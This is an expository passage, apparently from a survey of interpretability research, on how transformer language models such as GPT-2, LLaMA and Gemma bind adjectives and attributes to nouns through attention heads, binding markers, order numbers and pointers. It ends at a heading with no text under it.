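English also puts modifiers after nouns, as in "the beam with a notch", where the mask keeps information about "notch" from reaching the noun's position. Arnold and Gröbner (2025), in *Steering Prepositional Phrases in Language Models*, studied how the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 completes such phrases. Their 100 prompts first mention, for example, that a carpenter has a saw and a beam has a notch, then end with "The carpenter cuts the beam with a". The phrase describes the cutting if the model continues with "saw" and the beam if it continues with "notch".

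The model named the tool in 75% of cases, the noun's attribute in 4% and something else in the remaining 21%. To find the heads behind this preference, Arnold and Gröbner calculated how much the output of each of the 208 heads directly raised the score of one word over the other. Head 2 in layer 0, the model's first layer, stood out as favouring tools. When they multiplied its value vector by negative numbers from −1 to −5, tools fell to 33%, attributes rose to 36% and other words made up about 31%.

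This intervention changes what a head carries but not its attention, the opposite of the one in Pythia. A negative factor reverses the head's contribution, whereas ablation removes it, so the result does not show how the model would behave without the head. In the example prompts, the tool always comes before the attribute, so a preference for the item mentioned first could look like a preference for tools. The study examines which word the model writes next and does not cover the later step, after "notch" is written, in which the model still has to record that the notch belongs to the beam.

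### Why a head looks where it does

An attention weight shows that a head at "circle" reads from "blue", but not why. The reason could be that "blue" is a colour, that it is an adjective, or that it is nearby. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for separating such reasons, called QK attributions after the query and key.

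If a sparse autoencoder splits the residual stream at each position into features, the score between two positions splits as well. Write the vector at the noun as a sum of features q_i and the vector at the adjective as a sum of features k_j, each at its current strength, and let M be the query and key matrices combined. Leaving out the constant scaling, bias terms and the autoencoder's error, the score is then

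s = Σ_i Σ_j q_i · M k_j

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, and the researcher lists the largest terms. In the earlier example, "blue" scored 4 and "red" scored 2 at "circle". Suppose a "noun" feature at "circle" and a "colour word" feature at the adjective contribute 3 points to each score, since both adjectives are colour words. The remaining terms would then have to add 1 point for "blue" and subtract 1 for "red", probably because of position.

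The method's main weakness for adjectives is that it can miss the effect of position. Many models add position information while computing queries and keys, so it never appears among the features of the residual stream. Kamath and colleagues say they ignored position in their examples but expect it to matter when a text contains several possible matches. The method also explains one attention score at a time, whereas the attention weight depends on how that score compares with all the others.

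The closest example to a modifier and its noun is "Aunt Sally". When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly continues with "Sally". At the first "Sally", a group of heads reads from "Aunt" and writes a feature indicating that the previous token was "Aunt". Their attention scores come mainly from a "first name" feature at "Sally" and a "title preceding name" feature at "Aunt", so in this case the heads attend to the previous token partly because of its content. Their output also resembles the echo features that Wattenberg and Viégas predicted.

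Later heads use this kind of information. Kamath and colleagues weakened the features at "Sally" that mark it as the name of an aunt or uncle, but only where those heads compute their attention. The model then produced typical names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". This required intervening on roughly 3–10% of all heads, or fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the others. The remaining heads had evidently been shifting their attention to compensate, the kind of redundancy that Rivière and Trott suspect in 410M.

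Two other cases involve adjectives, but not a noun looking back to its modifier. When Haiku gives the opposite of the French word "petit" ("small"), an "adjective" feature on the key side helps certain heads find the word. When it judges whether a banana is yellow, heads at "yellow" read from "banana", as the mask requires, and respond to whether the colour suits the fruit. Replacing "yellow" with "red" inside their attention computation changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". These heads check the pair against general knowledge of bananas, so they would not help with a text about a blue banana and a yellow apple. Kamath and colleagues name binding between entities as a topic for future work.

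Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, approach the same problem without an autoencoder. They take query-key pairs that match on one chosen property and pairs that don't, with everything else held constant, and subtract one group's average query-key product from the other's. The difference isolates the parts of the query and key vectors that encode the property. In a small attention head that they trained on two known properties, swapping these parts between two items moved all the attention from one item to the other.

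Researchers have applied the method to binding in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B, using a task like the one Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied, with separate entities instead of adjectives. The researcher has to choose the property in advance. For adjectives, it could be whether the adjective belongs to the noun. "Red and shiny square" and "red circle shiny square" would be a suitable pair, since "red" describes the square only in the first.

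## How GPT-2 answers which colour an object has

Rivière and Trott measured how a modifier changes the vector at its noun, without asking the models questions about the noun. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) traces how GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, answers a question about an object's colour. Each prompt lists three objects on a table, such as "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter", and then asks "What color is the pencil?" The prompt ends with "A:", so the model has to produce the colour at the position of the colon.

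Each prompt starts with a solved example of the same kind, which is enough to make the model name a colour. In all 1,000 test prompts, it answered with one of the three colours in the second list. It named the right colour in 49.6% of them and another object's colour in the rest. Choosing at random among the three would give 33.3%, so a model that picked the right colour in a quarter of the prompts and chose at random in the others would score about the same.

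Merullo and colleagues used path patching, a more selective form of activation patching, to find the heads involved. They took two prompts that differ only in which object the question names. While the model processed one prompt, they replaced a single head's output with its output from the other prompt, and let the change reach only one destination, such as the final word scores or the queries of a later head. They measured how much the model's preference for the right colour fell. They first found the heads that affect the answer directly, then the heads that affect those.

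### Three groups of heads

The first group of heads works at the second "pencil", in the question. Duplicate-token heads such as (6,4) attend from a repeated word to its first occurrence. Induction heads such as (9,3) attend to the token after the first occurrence, here a comma.

At the colon, a second group of heads, which Merullo and colleagues call content gatherer heads, collects information about the question. The main ones are (11,6), (11,7) and (12,15), with a smaller contribution from (13,3), and they attend mostly to "pencil" and "color" in the question. Blocking this attention reduced accuracy to 35%, close to guessing, while doing the same to randomly chosen heads in these layers left it at 49.9%. Blocking attention to "pencil" alone lowered accuracy about as much as disabling the heads, but blocking attention to "color" alone didn't lower it, perhaps because the solved example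 already shows that the answer should be a colour.

The third group, the mover heads, also works at the colon. These heads attend to the three colour words in the list, and the more attention a word gets, the more they raise its score as the next word. Head (15,14) accounts for 28% of the model's preference for the right colour, and (16,15) for 13%.

Many of the same heads help GPT-2 Medium identify indirect objects. For example, when a story about Matthew and Robert ends with "Robert gave a ring to", the model predicts "Matthew". Of the 32 heads that matter most for either task, 25 (78%) matter for both.

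The division into three groups is only approximate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) tested it by swapping the weights of pairs of heads, which should barely change the model's predictions if the two heads do the same job. The resulting score approaches 1 when heads resemble others in their own group much more than heads outside it. The colour circuit's groups scored 0.02, compared with −0.28 for random groups and 0.21 for the published groups in GPT-2 Small's circuit for indirect objects. Groupings that an AI system proposed for the colour circuit scored at most 0.06, so the low score is probably not just the result of a few misplaced heads. Some heads may do several jobs, or do the same job in different ways.

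### The colour comes from the adjective's position

The mover heads read the answer from the position of "blue", not "pencil", so the model can output "blue" without a copy of the colour at the noun.

Copying could still help the mover heads select among the three colour words. The mask keeps "pencil" out of the vector at "blue", so these heads need information other than the noun itself. The circuit suggests that this information moves from the first "pencil" to the second and then to the colon. It might be the pencil's place in the list, which would direct the mover heads to the first colour, or it might be the colour itself. If an earlier head had copied "blue" onto the first "pencil", later heads could move that copy to the colon, and the mover heads could attend to the matching word.

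Path patching could not separate these possibilities because the two prompts in each pair have the same list and differ only in the question. The mask keeps the question from affecting earlier positions, so every vector at the list's positions is the same in both prompts. Swapping the output of a head that copies "blue" onto "pencil" would therefore change nothing, however important that head was.

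It would be more informative to patch the first "pencil" with its vector from a list that begins with a yellow pencil. A shift towards "yellow", the lighter's colour, would suggest that the vector carries a copied colour, while an unchanged answer would suggest that it carries the pencil's position in the list.

### Why the model names the wrong colour

Merullo and colleagues found the likely cause of the errors by comparing the two tasks. When GPT-2 Medium identifies indirect objects, three inhibition heads, (12,3), (13,4) and (13,13), steer the mover heads away from the repeated name. With coloured objects, these heads attend to all three colours and to the answer in the solved example. They don't attend more to the two wrong colours, so their output doesn't help the model choose the right one. Replacing their output with output from the other prompt improved the model's preference for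 the right colour by 1–3%.

A fourth head, (19,1), lowers the score of whatever word it attends to. In the task with names, it suppresses the wrong name. But with coloured objects it attends mostly to the first token of the prompt, the default behaviour that Elhage and colleagues described, and the listed colours typically get less than 5% of its attention.

The repair was to force these heads to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours.

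| Heads changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Head (19,1) | 78.1% |
| The three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The full repair introduced no new mistakes. On prompts the model had already answered correctly, the mover heads' attention to wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, while their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%.

This intervention tests the diagnosis but is not a practical fix, because the researchers had to know the right answer to decide where the heads should attend. The gain from (19,1) is unsurprising, since that head directly lowers the scores of the words it attends to. The result for the inhibition heads is better evidence, because they act mainly through the mover heads, which responded as expected from the other task. GPT-2 Medium can evidently use a good inhibition signal for colours but fails to produce one.

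Merullo and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the information about the question arrives too late. The content gatherer heads are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so (12,3) cannot use what (12,15) collects. A deeper model could have further inhibition heads in later layers, after this information is complete.

Mover head (19,15) attends too strongly to "brown", which accounts for a large share of the model's mistakes. The model also makes some errors because it is sensitive to the order of the objects.

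### Recalling items from a list

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024), by the same researchers, traces a second failure to signals between layers, this time in GPT-2 Small. Each prompt lists things to buy, such as "a plate, a pear, a pen, and a textbook", then repeats all but one in a different order and stops where the missing item should come. The researchers wrote 250 prompts for each length from 3 to 20 items. Accuracy fell as the lists grew, and the model tended to name the last item whether or not it was missing. The items have no adjectives, so the task tests how a model selects an item rather than how it binds a property to one.

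The analysis starts from the matrix A = W_O W_V, which determines what a head writes. A standard technique, the singular value decomposition, splits it into a sum of simple parts:

A = s_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + s_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + … + s_64 u_64 v_64ᵀ

Each part reads the residual stream along one direction, v_i, and writes along another, u_i, with strength s_i. Each head in GPT-2 Small has 64 such parts. Merullo and colleagues calculated how strongly each part of an inhibition head feeds into the matrices that determine where mover head (9,9) attends. For whole heads, this score was mostly noise, but one part of head (8,6) scored five standard deviations above that head's average. Deleting the highest-scoring part of a single inhibition head generally weakened the inhibition by 7–14%.

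They then replaced a head's entire output with one of these directions at different strengths. In sentences with two names, a single direction was enough to control which name the mover head avoided. Its effect depended on whether a name came first or second, regardless of what the name was. They compare this content-independent signal to the binding IDs of Feng and Steinhardt. The result also makes place a plausible clue in the colour task, although the circuit for that task is in a different model.

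Longer lists needed three directions. Merullo and colleagues tested a grid of points in the three-dimensional space these directions form and recorded which item the mover head attended to most at each point. The first and last items had their own regions, and each additional item occupied a wedge between them. At around nine or ten items, the wedges became small and started to break up.

Setting the three signals to suit the right answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86% for lists of three. For lists of eight, it raised accuracy to about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieved on lists of four. As in the colour task, the researchers had to know the right answer to choose the setting. The remaining errors in long lists fit their view that the space is too small to keep so many places distinct. Larger models of the period, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, also got worse as lists grew,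 but more slowly.

### What has changed in newer models

Several newer models do well on the task with three coloured objects that GPT-2 had difficulty with. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) tested five open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on a version of it. Qwen answered correctly 100% of the time, Llama 3 99%, Mistral 93% and Gemma 2 88%. OLMo scored only 55% despite having about as many parameters as Mistral, so size alone does not explain the improvement. The original task comes from the BIG-Bench collection. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best models scored above 90% on the collection's harder subset by early 2025, and it replaces all 23 tasks in that subset with more difficult ones.

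Finding a missing item remained hard for longer. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models can tell what someone has removed from a text, and the models of the time did poorly. Putting placeholders in the gaps helped substantially, which supports the idea that attention has trouble with absence because a missing item leaves no token to attend to. This may also partly explain GPT-2's trouble with shopping lists, where the answer is the item missing from the second list.

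Newer models still use some of the same components for several tasks. Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest set of connections that preserves 85% of a model's performance on a task. The coloured-object task needed 3% of all connections on average. They compared this set with the sets for identifying indirect objects and for tracking which object is in which box. For each pair of these sets, an average of 27% of the connections in either set were in both. The median across all pairs of tasks in the study was 11%. Every set included all the MLPs. The search in GPT-2 Medium did not examine the role of MLPs because it patched only attention heads.

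The comparison prompts in this study changed the colours as well as the question, so the search could in principle detect heads that copy a colour onto a noun. But Hanna and colleagues did not work out what individual heads do, so their results don't show whether these models read the colour from the adjective, as GPT-2 Medium does.

Studies of related tasks give some idea of how newer models locate the relevant token. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) examines texts in which the attributes of entities change. A small set of heads in Gemma and Llama models passes the updated binding along and uses it when a question names the entity. In Llama models, the binding information is mainly in the key vectors, which help determine where a head attends. Merullo and colleagues did not identify the corresponding information at "blue" in GPT-2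 Medium. GPT-2 Small has trouble with the middle of long lists. Similarly, in the newer models that Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied, position was a reliable guide only near the beginning and end.

*Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) studied Qwen3-32B, a much larger open model, using descriptions of eight characters. Probes could recover a character's trait from that character's own description and also from the next character's description, where the model stored it in a largely separate set of directions. The model used only the copy in the character's own description to answer questions such as who the tall character is. The second copy helped with other questions, such as who came next in the list.

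The same study found a harder case, in which one word belongs to two statements. In "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food", the food is both what Alice prepares and what Bob consumes. The next sentence swaps the names and replaces food with drinks, and the model must identify what Bob prepares. Open models, including a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, performed near chance, and GPT-4o also did poorly. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could answer correctly, but Bogdan and Lindsey do not know what mechanism they use.

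## Shared markers on the colour and the shape

GPT-2 Medium reads the answer "blue" from the adjective's position, so its later heads must receive some signal linking that colour to the pencil. A binding ID, a marker shared by both words of a pair, could be that signal. Feng and Steinhardt introduce the idea with a "green square" and a "blue circle", but most of their experiments are about people and countries, and in their sentences about shapes the colour comes after a verb.

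### A marker added to each word

In their main task, the model reads that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. It then has to name the city where Bob lives. The people are the entities and the countries are their attributes. The hypothesis is that the model numbers the pairs and adds a vector for that number to both members. In pair k, the vectors at the two positions are

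entity: f_E(e) + b_E(k)

attribute: f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here f_E(e) represents the entity, such as Bob, f_A(a) represents the attribute, such as Thailand, and b_E(k) and b_A(k) are the markers. The two markers of a pair can be different vectors, as long as the model has learned that b_E(2) goes with b_A(2). When asked about Bob, the model finds the marker at "Bob" and retrieves the country with the corresponding marker.

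The hypothesis makes two predictions. The first, factorizability, is that an experimenter can replace one word's vector without disturbing the pairing. Suppose the experimenter replaces the vector at "France" with the vector at "Italy" from a text that begins with Carol living in the capital of Italy. "Italy" also belongs to the first pair in its text, so it has the same marker, b_A(1), and the model should now say that Alice lives in Rome. If the model instead copied each person's name onto the country and searched for that copy, it would fail to answer a question about Alice, because the vector at "Italy" would carry Carol's name.

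Feng and Steinhardt tested this on Meta's LLaMA-30b. They replaced a word's vector in every layer at once, which avoids choosing a layer but does not show where the marker first appears. After they replaced the first country, the model gave the new country's capital for the first person, and its answer for the second person did not change. When they replaced both the first person and the first country, the model matched the new person with the new country. When asked about the person they had removed, it did not clearly favour any one answer.

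The second prediction, position independence, is that the pairing holds when only the vectors' apparent positions change. Moving the two people past each other barely changed the answers. Moving the countries had a small effect, because the country that seemed to come later got a higher score regardless of which person the question named. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a bias and correct for it by subtracting the typical score for each place in the list.

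### Exchanging the markers

A more direct test changes the markers and leaves the words alone. The markers themselves are unknown, but their difference can be estimated from averages:

Δ_A = b_A(2) − b_A(1) ≈ average vector at second attributes − average vector at first attributes

Over 500 samples the individual countries average out. Adding Δ_A to the vector at "France" then gives it the second marker:

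f_A(France) + b_A(1) + Δ_A = f_A(France) + b_A(2)

Subtracting Δ_A from the vector at "Thailand" gives it the first marker. The same procedure works for the people's names. The table shows how often LLaMA-30b still answered according to the original text.

| Markers exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
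| People only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Guessing between the two countries would score 0.5, so a score near zero means the model reversed the pairing. Exchanging both sets restored the original answers because the markers matched again. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, with scores of at least 0.97.

The model could also reason from the altered pairing. In a harder task for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, the question added facts such as "The person living in Paris likes tan" and asked which colour Elizabeth likes. Accuracy for the two people was 0.73 and 0.79, fell to between 0.24 and 0.28 after either exchange alone, and recovered to 0.71 and 0.77 after both.

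Another version tied three words together, as in "Carol from Italy likes arts", and the model had to name one of them given the other two. Swapping one set of markers lowered accuracy from 1.00 to at most 0.03. A noun with two adjectives, such as "small red square", would also need a marker that covers three words.

The markers appear to lie in a continuous space. In LLaMA-13b, Feng and Steinhardt erased the difference between the two pairs and then added new markers, which were mixtures of the original ones in various proportions. The model could tell the pairs apart when the new markers were far from each other, but accuracy fell to about 50% when they were close. Such crowding could cause errors in long lists, much as it did among the three directions that GPT-2 Small uses for shopping lists.

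These markers could just be order numbers. Δ_A contains everything that regularly distinguishes second attributes from first ones, and in these texts the second attribute always belongs to pair two. The position test shows that the model does not rely on token positions when it retrieves the answer, but the test does not rule out an order number that the model has already written into the vectors.

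### Why "the square is green" is a different case

The sentences about shapes have the form "The square is green. The circle is blue.", and the model is asked which shape is coloured green. The colour comes after the noun and the verb, and the model has to answer with the noun. Feng and Steinhardt chose this arrangement to check that the entity in the question need not be a noun. They did not test the phrase "green square", although it is their opening example.

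With this word order, the causal mask prevents the model from copying the colour onto the noun, but the model could still copy "square" onto "green". Under the marker hypothesis, replacing the vector at "green" with the vector at "yellow" from a text about a yellow star should make the model output "yellow" as the square's colour. If the model had copied the noun instead, the new vector would link yellow to the star. Feng and Steinhardt repeated their replacement tests on the shapes, and the only failure they single out is in another task, where each attribute is a whole biography. This is evidence for markers when the colour follows the noun, but it doesn't show what the model does when the adjective comes first and can be copied onto the noun.

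Markers from the shapes also work in other sentences. In sentences about three people and three countries, the researchers erased the differences between the markers, which reduced accuracy to about chance (0.33). They then added marker differences measured in another task.

| Source of the markers | Accuracy on people and countries |
|---|---|
| The same task | 0.88 |
| Two lists joined by "respectively" | 0.87 |
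| People and the fruit they like | 0.80 |
| Coloured shapes | 0.71 |
| Biographies | 0.47 |
| Random vectors | 0.31 |

The score of 0.71 shows that a colour and a shape get markers similar to those of a person and a country, as expected if the markers are order numbers. The "respectively" sentences name all the people before any of the countries, so the markers do not depend on the two words being next to each other. For adjectives, this independence would be a weakness as well as a strength, because in phrases like "red square and blue circle" an adjective usually describes the noun next to it.

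In the Pythia and LLaMA families, markers worked better in larger models and were clear only in those. Rivière and Trott found that a modifier changes the vector at "lamb" even in a Pythia model with 14 million parameters. Changing a noun's vector to reflect its adjective therefore seems simpler than using markers to keep several pairs apart.

All these experiments concern how the model stores text it has already processed. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced an earlier vector, they deliberately kept the later ones fixed, and they did not study how attention builds the markers.

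### Direct binding

The exception they found is closer to copying. In a multiple-choice task, the prompt lists two options, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", before a film review, and the model has to give the letter of the option that fits the review. LLaMA-30b could not do the task in this order, so they used Tulu-13b, a model trained to follow instructions.

The researchers took vectors from a second prompt with the letters swapped, so that "Negative" was still the first option but now had the letter A, and used them to replace longer and longer stretches at the end of each line. Replacing the vectors at "ative", the last piece of "Negative", and at the blank after it was enough to reverse the answers almost completely. Both prompts have the same tokens at these positions, and the option is in the same place, so a binding ID would also be the same. The vectors could differ only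 because information about the letter had reached them. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding.

An option's letter comes before it, just as an adjective comes before its noun, so attention could carry "red" to "square" in the same way. But the evidence comes from one brief experiment on one model, and ordinary phrases lack the layout of a list of labelled options. A similar test for adjectives would replace the vector at "square" in "red square and blue circle" with the one from "blue square and red circle". Because the noun and its position would stay the same, an order number could not explain a change in the answer.

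### Order numbers

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked for such numbers in the model's vectors. Their texts list seven objects in seven boxes. One begins with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and ends with "Box Z contains the". They collected the vectors at the box's letter in this last phrase and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the vectors for the boxes lined up along one direction in the order the text introduced the boxes.

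Moving the vector for Box Z one step along this direction changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone", and two steps changed it to "map". Further steps gave "map" again, then "string", "watch" and "meat", so the model skipped the coat, the fourth item in the list. Dai and colleagues explain such repeats and gaps by noting that each number covers a range of values along the direction, so a fixed step can stay inside a range or jump over one.

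To separate order from token position, they put filler of different lengths, such as "I will find out that", before the list. This moves every box to a later token position but keeps the boxes in the same order. The value along the direction correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with the length of the filler. The marker therefore seems to reflect a box's place in the list more than its token position.

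Another test weakens the case that shared order values represent binding. The researchers rewrote the texts so that the objects were no longer in the boxes, as in "the bell and Box F are scattered around". The order values of each object and its former box remained almost as strongly correlated as before. If colours and shapes get order values in the same way, a colour could share a value with a shape it does not describe, and the model would need some other way to record that the two are unrelated.

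Dai and colleagues examined only the words in the query, so their results show how the model looks for an answer, not how it labels the list while reading it. Their later study, *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026), examines the words in the text itself and gives each person two attributes of the same kind. For example, Jose was born in Austin and now lives in Berlin, so one number for Jose could not distinguish the two cities.

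In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B, the vector at each city contained two numbers, one for the person and one for the relation, such as being born in a place or living there. The pairs of numbers formed a grid when plotted. The researchers moved the vector at "Berlin" to different points on this grid and asked the model which city Jose lives in. The score for "Berlin" was highest in the cell for the second person and the second relation and fell with distance from that cell. Disturbing the vectors within the grid's plane reduced accuracy, while disturbing them in a random plane had little or no effect.

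A single adjective might not need the second number, because "red" is recognisable as a colour and "small" as a size. The grid would be more useful for "a square with a red border and a blue centre", where both colours belong to the same shape. The study did not test such descriptions.

### Three ways to retrieve an answer

Order numbers work well in short lists, and Feng and Steinhardt used no more than three pairs for most of their tests. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used up to 20 groups, and the models supplemented order (the positional mechanism) with the two other methods described earlier. These were matching the word in the question (the symbolic mechanism, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call lexical) and following a pointer to the answer (the reflexive mechanism).

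They separated the three by replacing the vector at the last position of the prompt. The original text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The replacement comes from a text in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and which asks what Ann loves. Each mechanism then predicts a different answer to the original question:

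| What the replaced vector passes on | Answer |
|---|---|
| "Second group" | Jam |
| "Ann" | Ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | Pie |
| Nothing relevant | Tea |

The experiments covered nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers ran two of the ten tasks on all nine models and the full set on two of them. In the middle of the list, where position is an unreliable guide, the effect of the positional mechanism spread over neighbouring groups, so a vector meaning "tenth" could also favour the ninth or eleventh item. The other two mechanisms favoured one item sharply. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the score of item i as a sum:

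score(i) = positional bell curve around i_P + symbolic bonus if i = i_L + reflexive bonus if i = i_R

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the three mechanisms select. The bell curve is wide in the middle of the list and narrow near the ends. For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, this formula reproduced the model's answer probabilities with an average similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula that used only the exact order number reached 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all items as equally likely.

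The balance between the symbolic and reflexive mechanisms depends on word order. When the answer was the last word in its group, removing the symbolic term reduced the similarity to 0.75, while removing the reflexive term left it at 0.92. When the answer was the first word, the similarity was 0.94 without the symbolic term and 0.69 without the reflexive term. The causal mask explains the difference. In "Tim loves tea", the model can find "tea" by matching content but needs a pointer to find "Tim".

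None of the ten tasks pairs an adjective with its noun, but the same reasoning gives a prediction for "red square". The answer to "Which shape is red?" is the last word of the pair, so the model could search for a noun with "red" copied onto it. This resembles one of the symbolic circuits that *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) reports in models trained from scratch on colours and shapes. The answer to "What colour is the square?" is the first word, which has no information about the square because it comes before it, so the model would need either a full copy of the colour at "square" or a pointer from there back to "red".

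### A pointer is not a copy

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the vector held a pointer or the answer itself by using a word that was not in the original text. They took the replacement vector from a text in which Ann loves cod. If the vector held the answer, the model should output "cod". It did not when they replaced the vector in the last layer before retrieval, presumably because the pointer had no target in the original text. The same replacement one layer later produced "cod", so the model could output a word absent from the text.

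They also found that in Gemma 2, the words of the list contain the pointer in layers 6 to 12, earlier than the information for the other two mechanisms, which matters in layers 12 to 19. When the answer was the first word of its group, the researchers stopped the word in the question, in layers 8 to 12, from attending to its earlier mention, and accuracy fell to 6%. The second "tea", in the question, apparently has to get the pointer from the first. GPT-2 Medium has attention heads that attend from "pencil" in the question to the first "pencil", though nobody has shown that they carry a pointer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues relate such retrieval to the "lookback" described in earlier work, in which a later token matches an address at an earlier one.

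The earlier test for copying replaces the vector at "square" with one from a text about a yellow square. If the model does not answer "yellow", the vector may still have held a pointer to that word, which is useless in a text without it. In the direct-binding experiment, both letters appeared in both prompts, so the vectors at "ative" could have held either the letter or a pointer to it. A researcher would need both kinds of test to tell whether an adjective leaves a copy or a pointer at its noun.

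Individual attention heads can use more than one of these signals. Lee and colleagues examined nine heads in Llama 3.1 8B that attend to the right box in lists of nine objects and boxes. Order took up two or three dimensions of the heads' queries and keys, and the object's identity took up nine or ten. Swapping either part between two boxes moved some of the attention from one to the other, and swapping both moved most of it. Part of the attention score remained unexplained, so these heads probably respond to other information too.

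Length also changes the mixture. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted up to 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the symbolic mechanism weakened, and the positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except in the first group. An adjective usually stays next to its noun even in a long text, but a question about the noun may come much later. Retrieval could then fail even if the model had connected the two words correctly.

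### When a pairing changes

Later text can also update earlier information. Oh and Demberg gave models a description of three boxes containing a rabbit, a sock and a toy, then an instruction to swap the contents of two boxes, and then a question about one of the boxes. A model might work out the new contents as soon as it reads the instruction, or it might keep the original pairs and apply the swap only when the question requires it.

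The evidence favours the second possibility. Replacing the vector at the end of the swap sentence had a weaker effect than replacing the one at the colon where the model gives its answer. Information about the object came from its first mention, without passing through an updated vector for the box. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough for an accuracy of 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the whole model and 0.34 for random sets of 38 heads.

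In this experiment, Oh and Demberg also tested whether heads match the markers in their queries and keys, as Feng and Steinhardt had speculated. They changed the marker in the queries, the keys, or both for the heads that select the object, and counted how often those heads' strongest attention moved to the other pair.

| Model | Query changed | Keys changed | Both changed | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
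| Gemma 2 9B | 47% | 31% | 12% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4% | 14% | 8% | 8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1% | 30% | 34% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 36% | 27% | 12% |

If the heads work by matching, either change alone should redirect attention, and the effects should cancel when both are made together. Gemma 2 shows this pattern clearly, but Gemma 3 shows it faintly at most. In the Llama models, changing the query had little effect and the effects did not cancel when both were changed, so either their heads select the object in some other way or the estimated markers miss part of what the heads use.

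The same difficulty would arise after "The red square and the blue circle swap colours". The mask prevents the model from revising the vector at "square", so a copy of "red" there would be out of date. The model would have to correct for this at a later position, for example by looking up the circle's marker when answering a question about the square.

### What makes markers emerge in training

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch to find out when markers appear. Their example of the binding task is "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", and the answer is "tall" because each adjective follows its name. The experiments used arbitrary tokens instead of words, with new pairings in every sequence.

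In a transformer the size of GPT-2 Small, the researchers subtracted the average vector for questions about the first pair at the last token and added the one for the second pair, or the reverse. The model then gave the other pair's attribute in 100% of cases, even for names not used to calculate the averages. Two heads in the first layer retrieved the marker, and heads in several later layers retrieved the attribute. As in the earlier studies, the marker could be just an order number, since it distinguishes the first pair from the second.

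The rate depended heavily on the variety of the training data. It fell to 23% with a vocabulary of only five tokens. It also fell when some tokens appeared only as entities and others only as attributes, and was 44% when every token had a fixed role. Natural language is closer to this last condition, because "red" is usually a modifier and "square" usually a noun. But Li and Webb tested these networks with the roles reversed, which is like asking a language model about a "square red". The 44% therefore measures how well markers transfer to words in unfamiliar roles, which is rarely necessary for ordinary adjectives.

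The type of network mattered much less. An MLP without attention also reached 100%, but it received the whole sequence as one long vector, so it did not have to move information between positions. A transformer processing "red square" must do so, and the MLP's success does not show which heads move this information or whether they carry a marker, a pointer or the colour itself.

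## Copying the colour or counting positions in a small transformer

Researchers can more easily tell whether a noun's position receives the colour itself or only a marker when the model is small enough to test link by link. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues trained such a transformer from scratch on pairs like "red circle", with the colour directly before the shape. The model connected colours and shapes by counting pairs after training on text alone, but copied the colour onto the shape after further training that included pictures.

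Each text lists some coloured shapes, then gives every shape a label, and ends with a colour. The model has to produce the label of the shape that has this colour. With three shapes, a text could contain:

- List: red circle green triangle blue star
- Labels: star A, circle B, triangle C
- Question: green

The answer is C, because the triangle is green and has the label C. "Green" never appears next to "C", so the model has to connect them through the triangle or something that stands for it. The labels also come in a different order from the shapes, so returning the second label would be wrong. The actual texts use numbered tokens instead of English words, with 216 colours and 216 shapes.

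The transformer has 12 layers with four attention heads each, a causal mask, and vectors of only 128 entries. Everything before the answer is random, so training could reward only the final label, not the intermediate step of working out which shape was green. Training on the full task from the start was highly unstable, so Buzeta and colleagues began with two pairs and eight colours, then added more colours, longer lists and shuffled orders. The text-only model reached perfect accuracy on lists of up to eight shapes, the longest used.

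### Three routes to the same label

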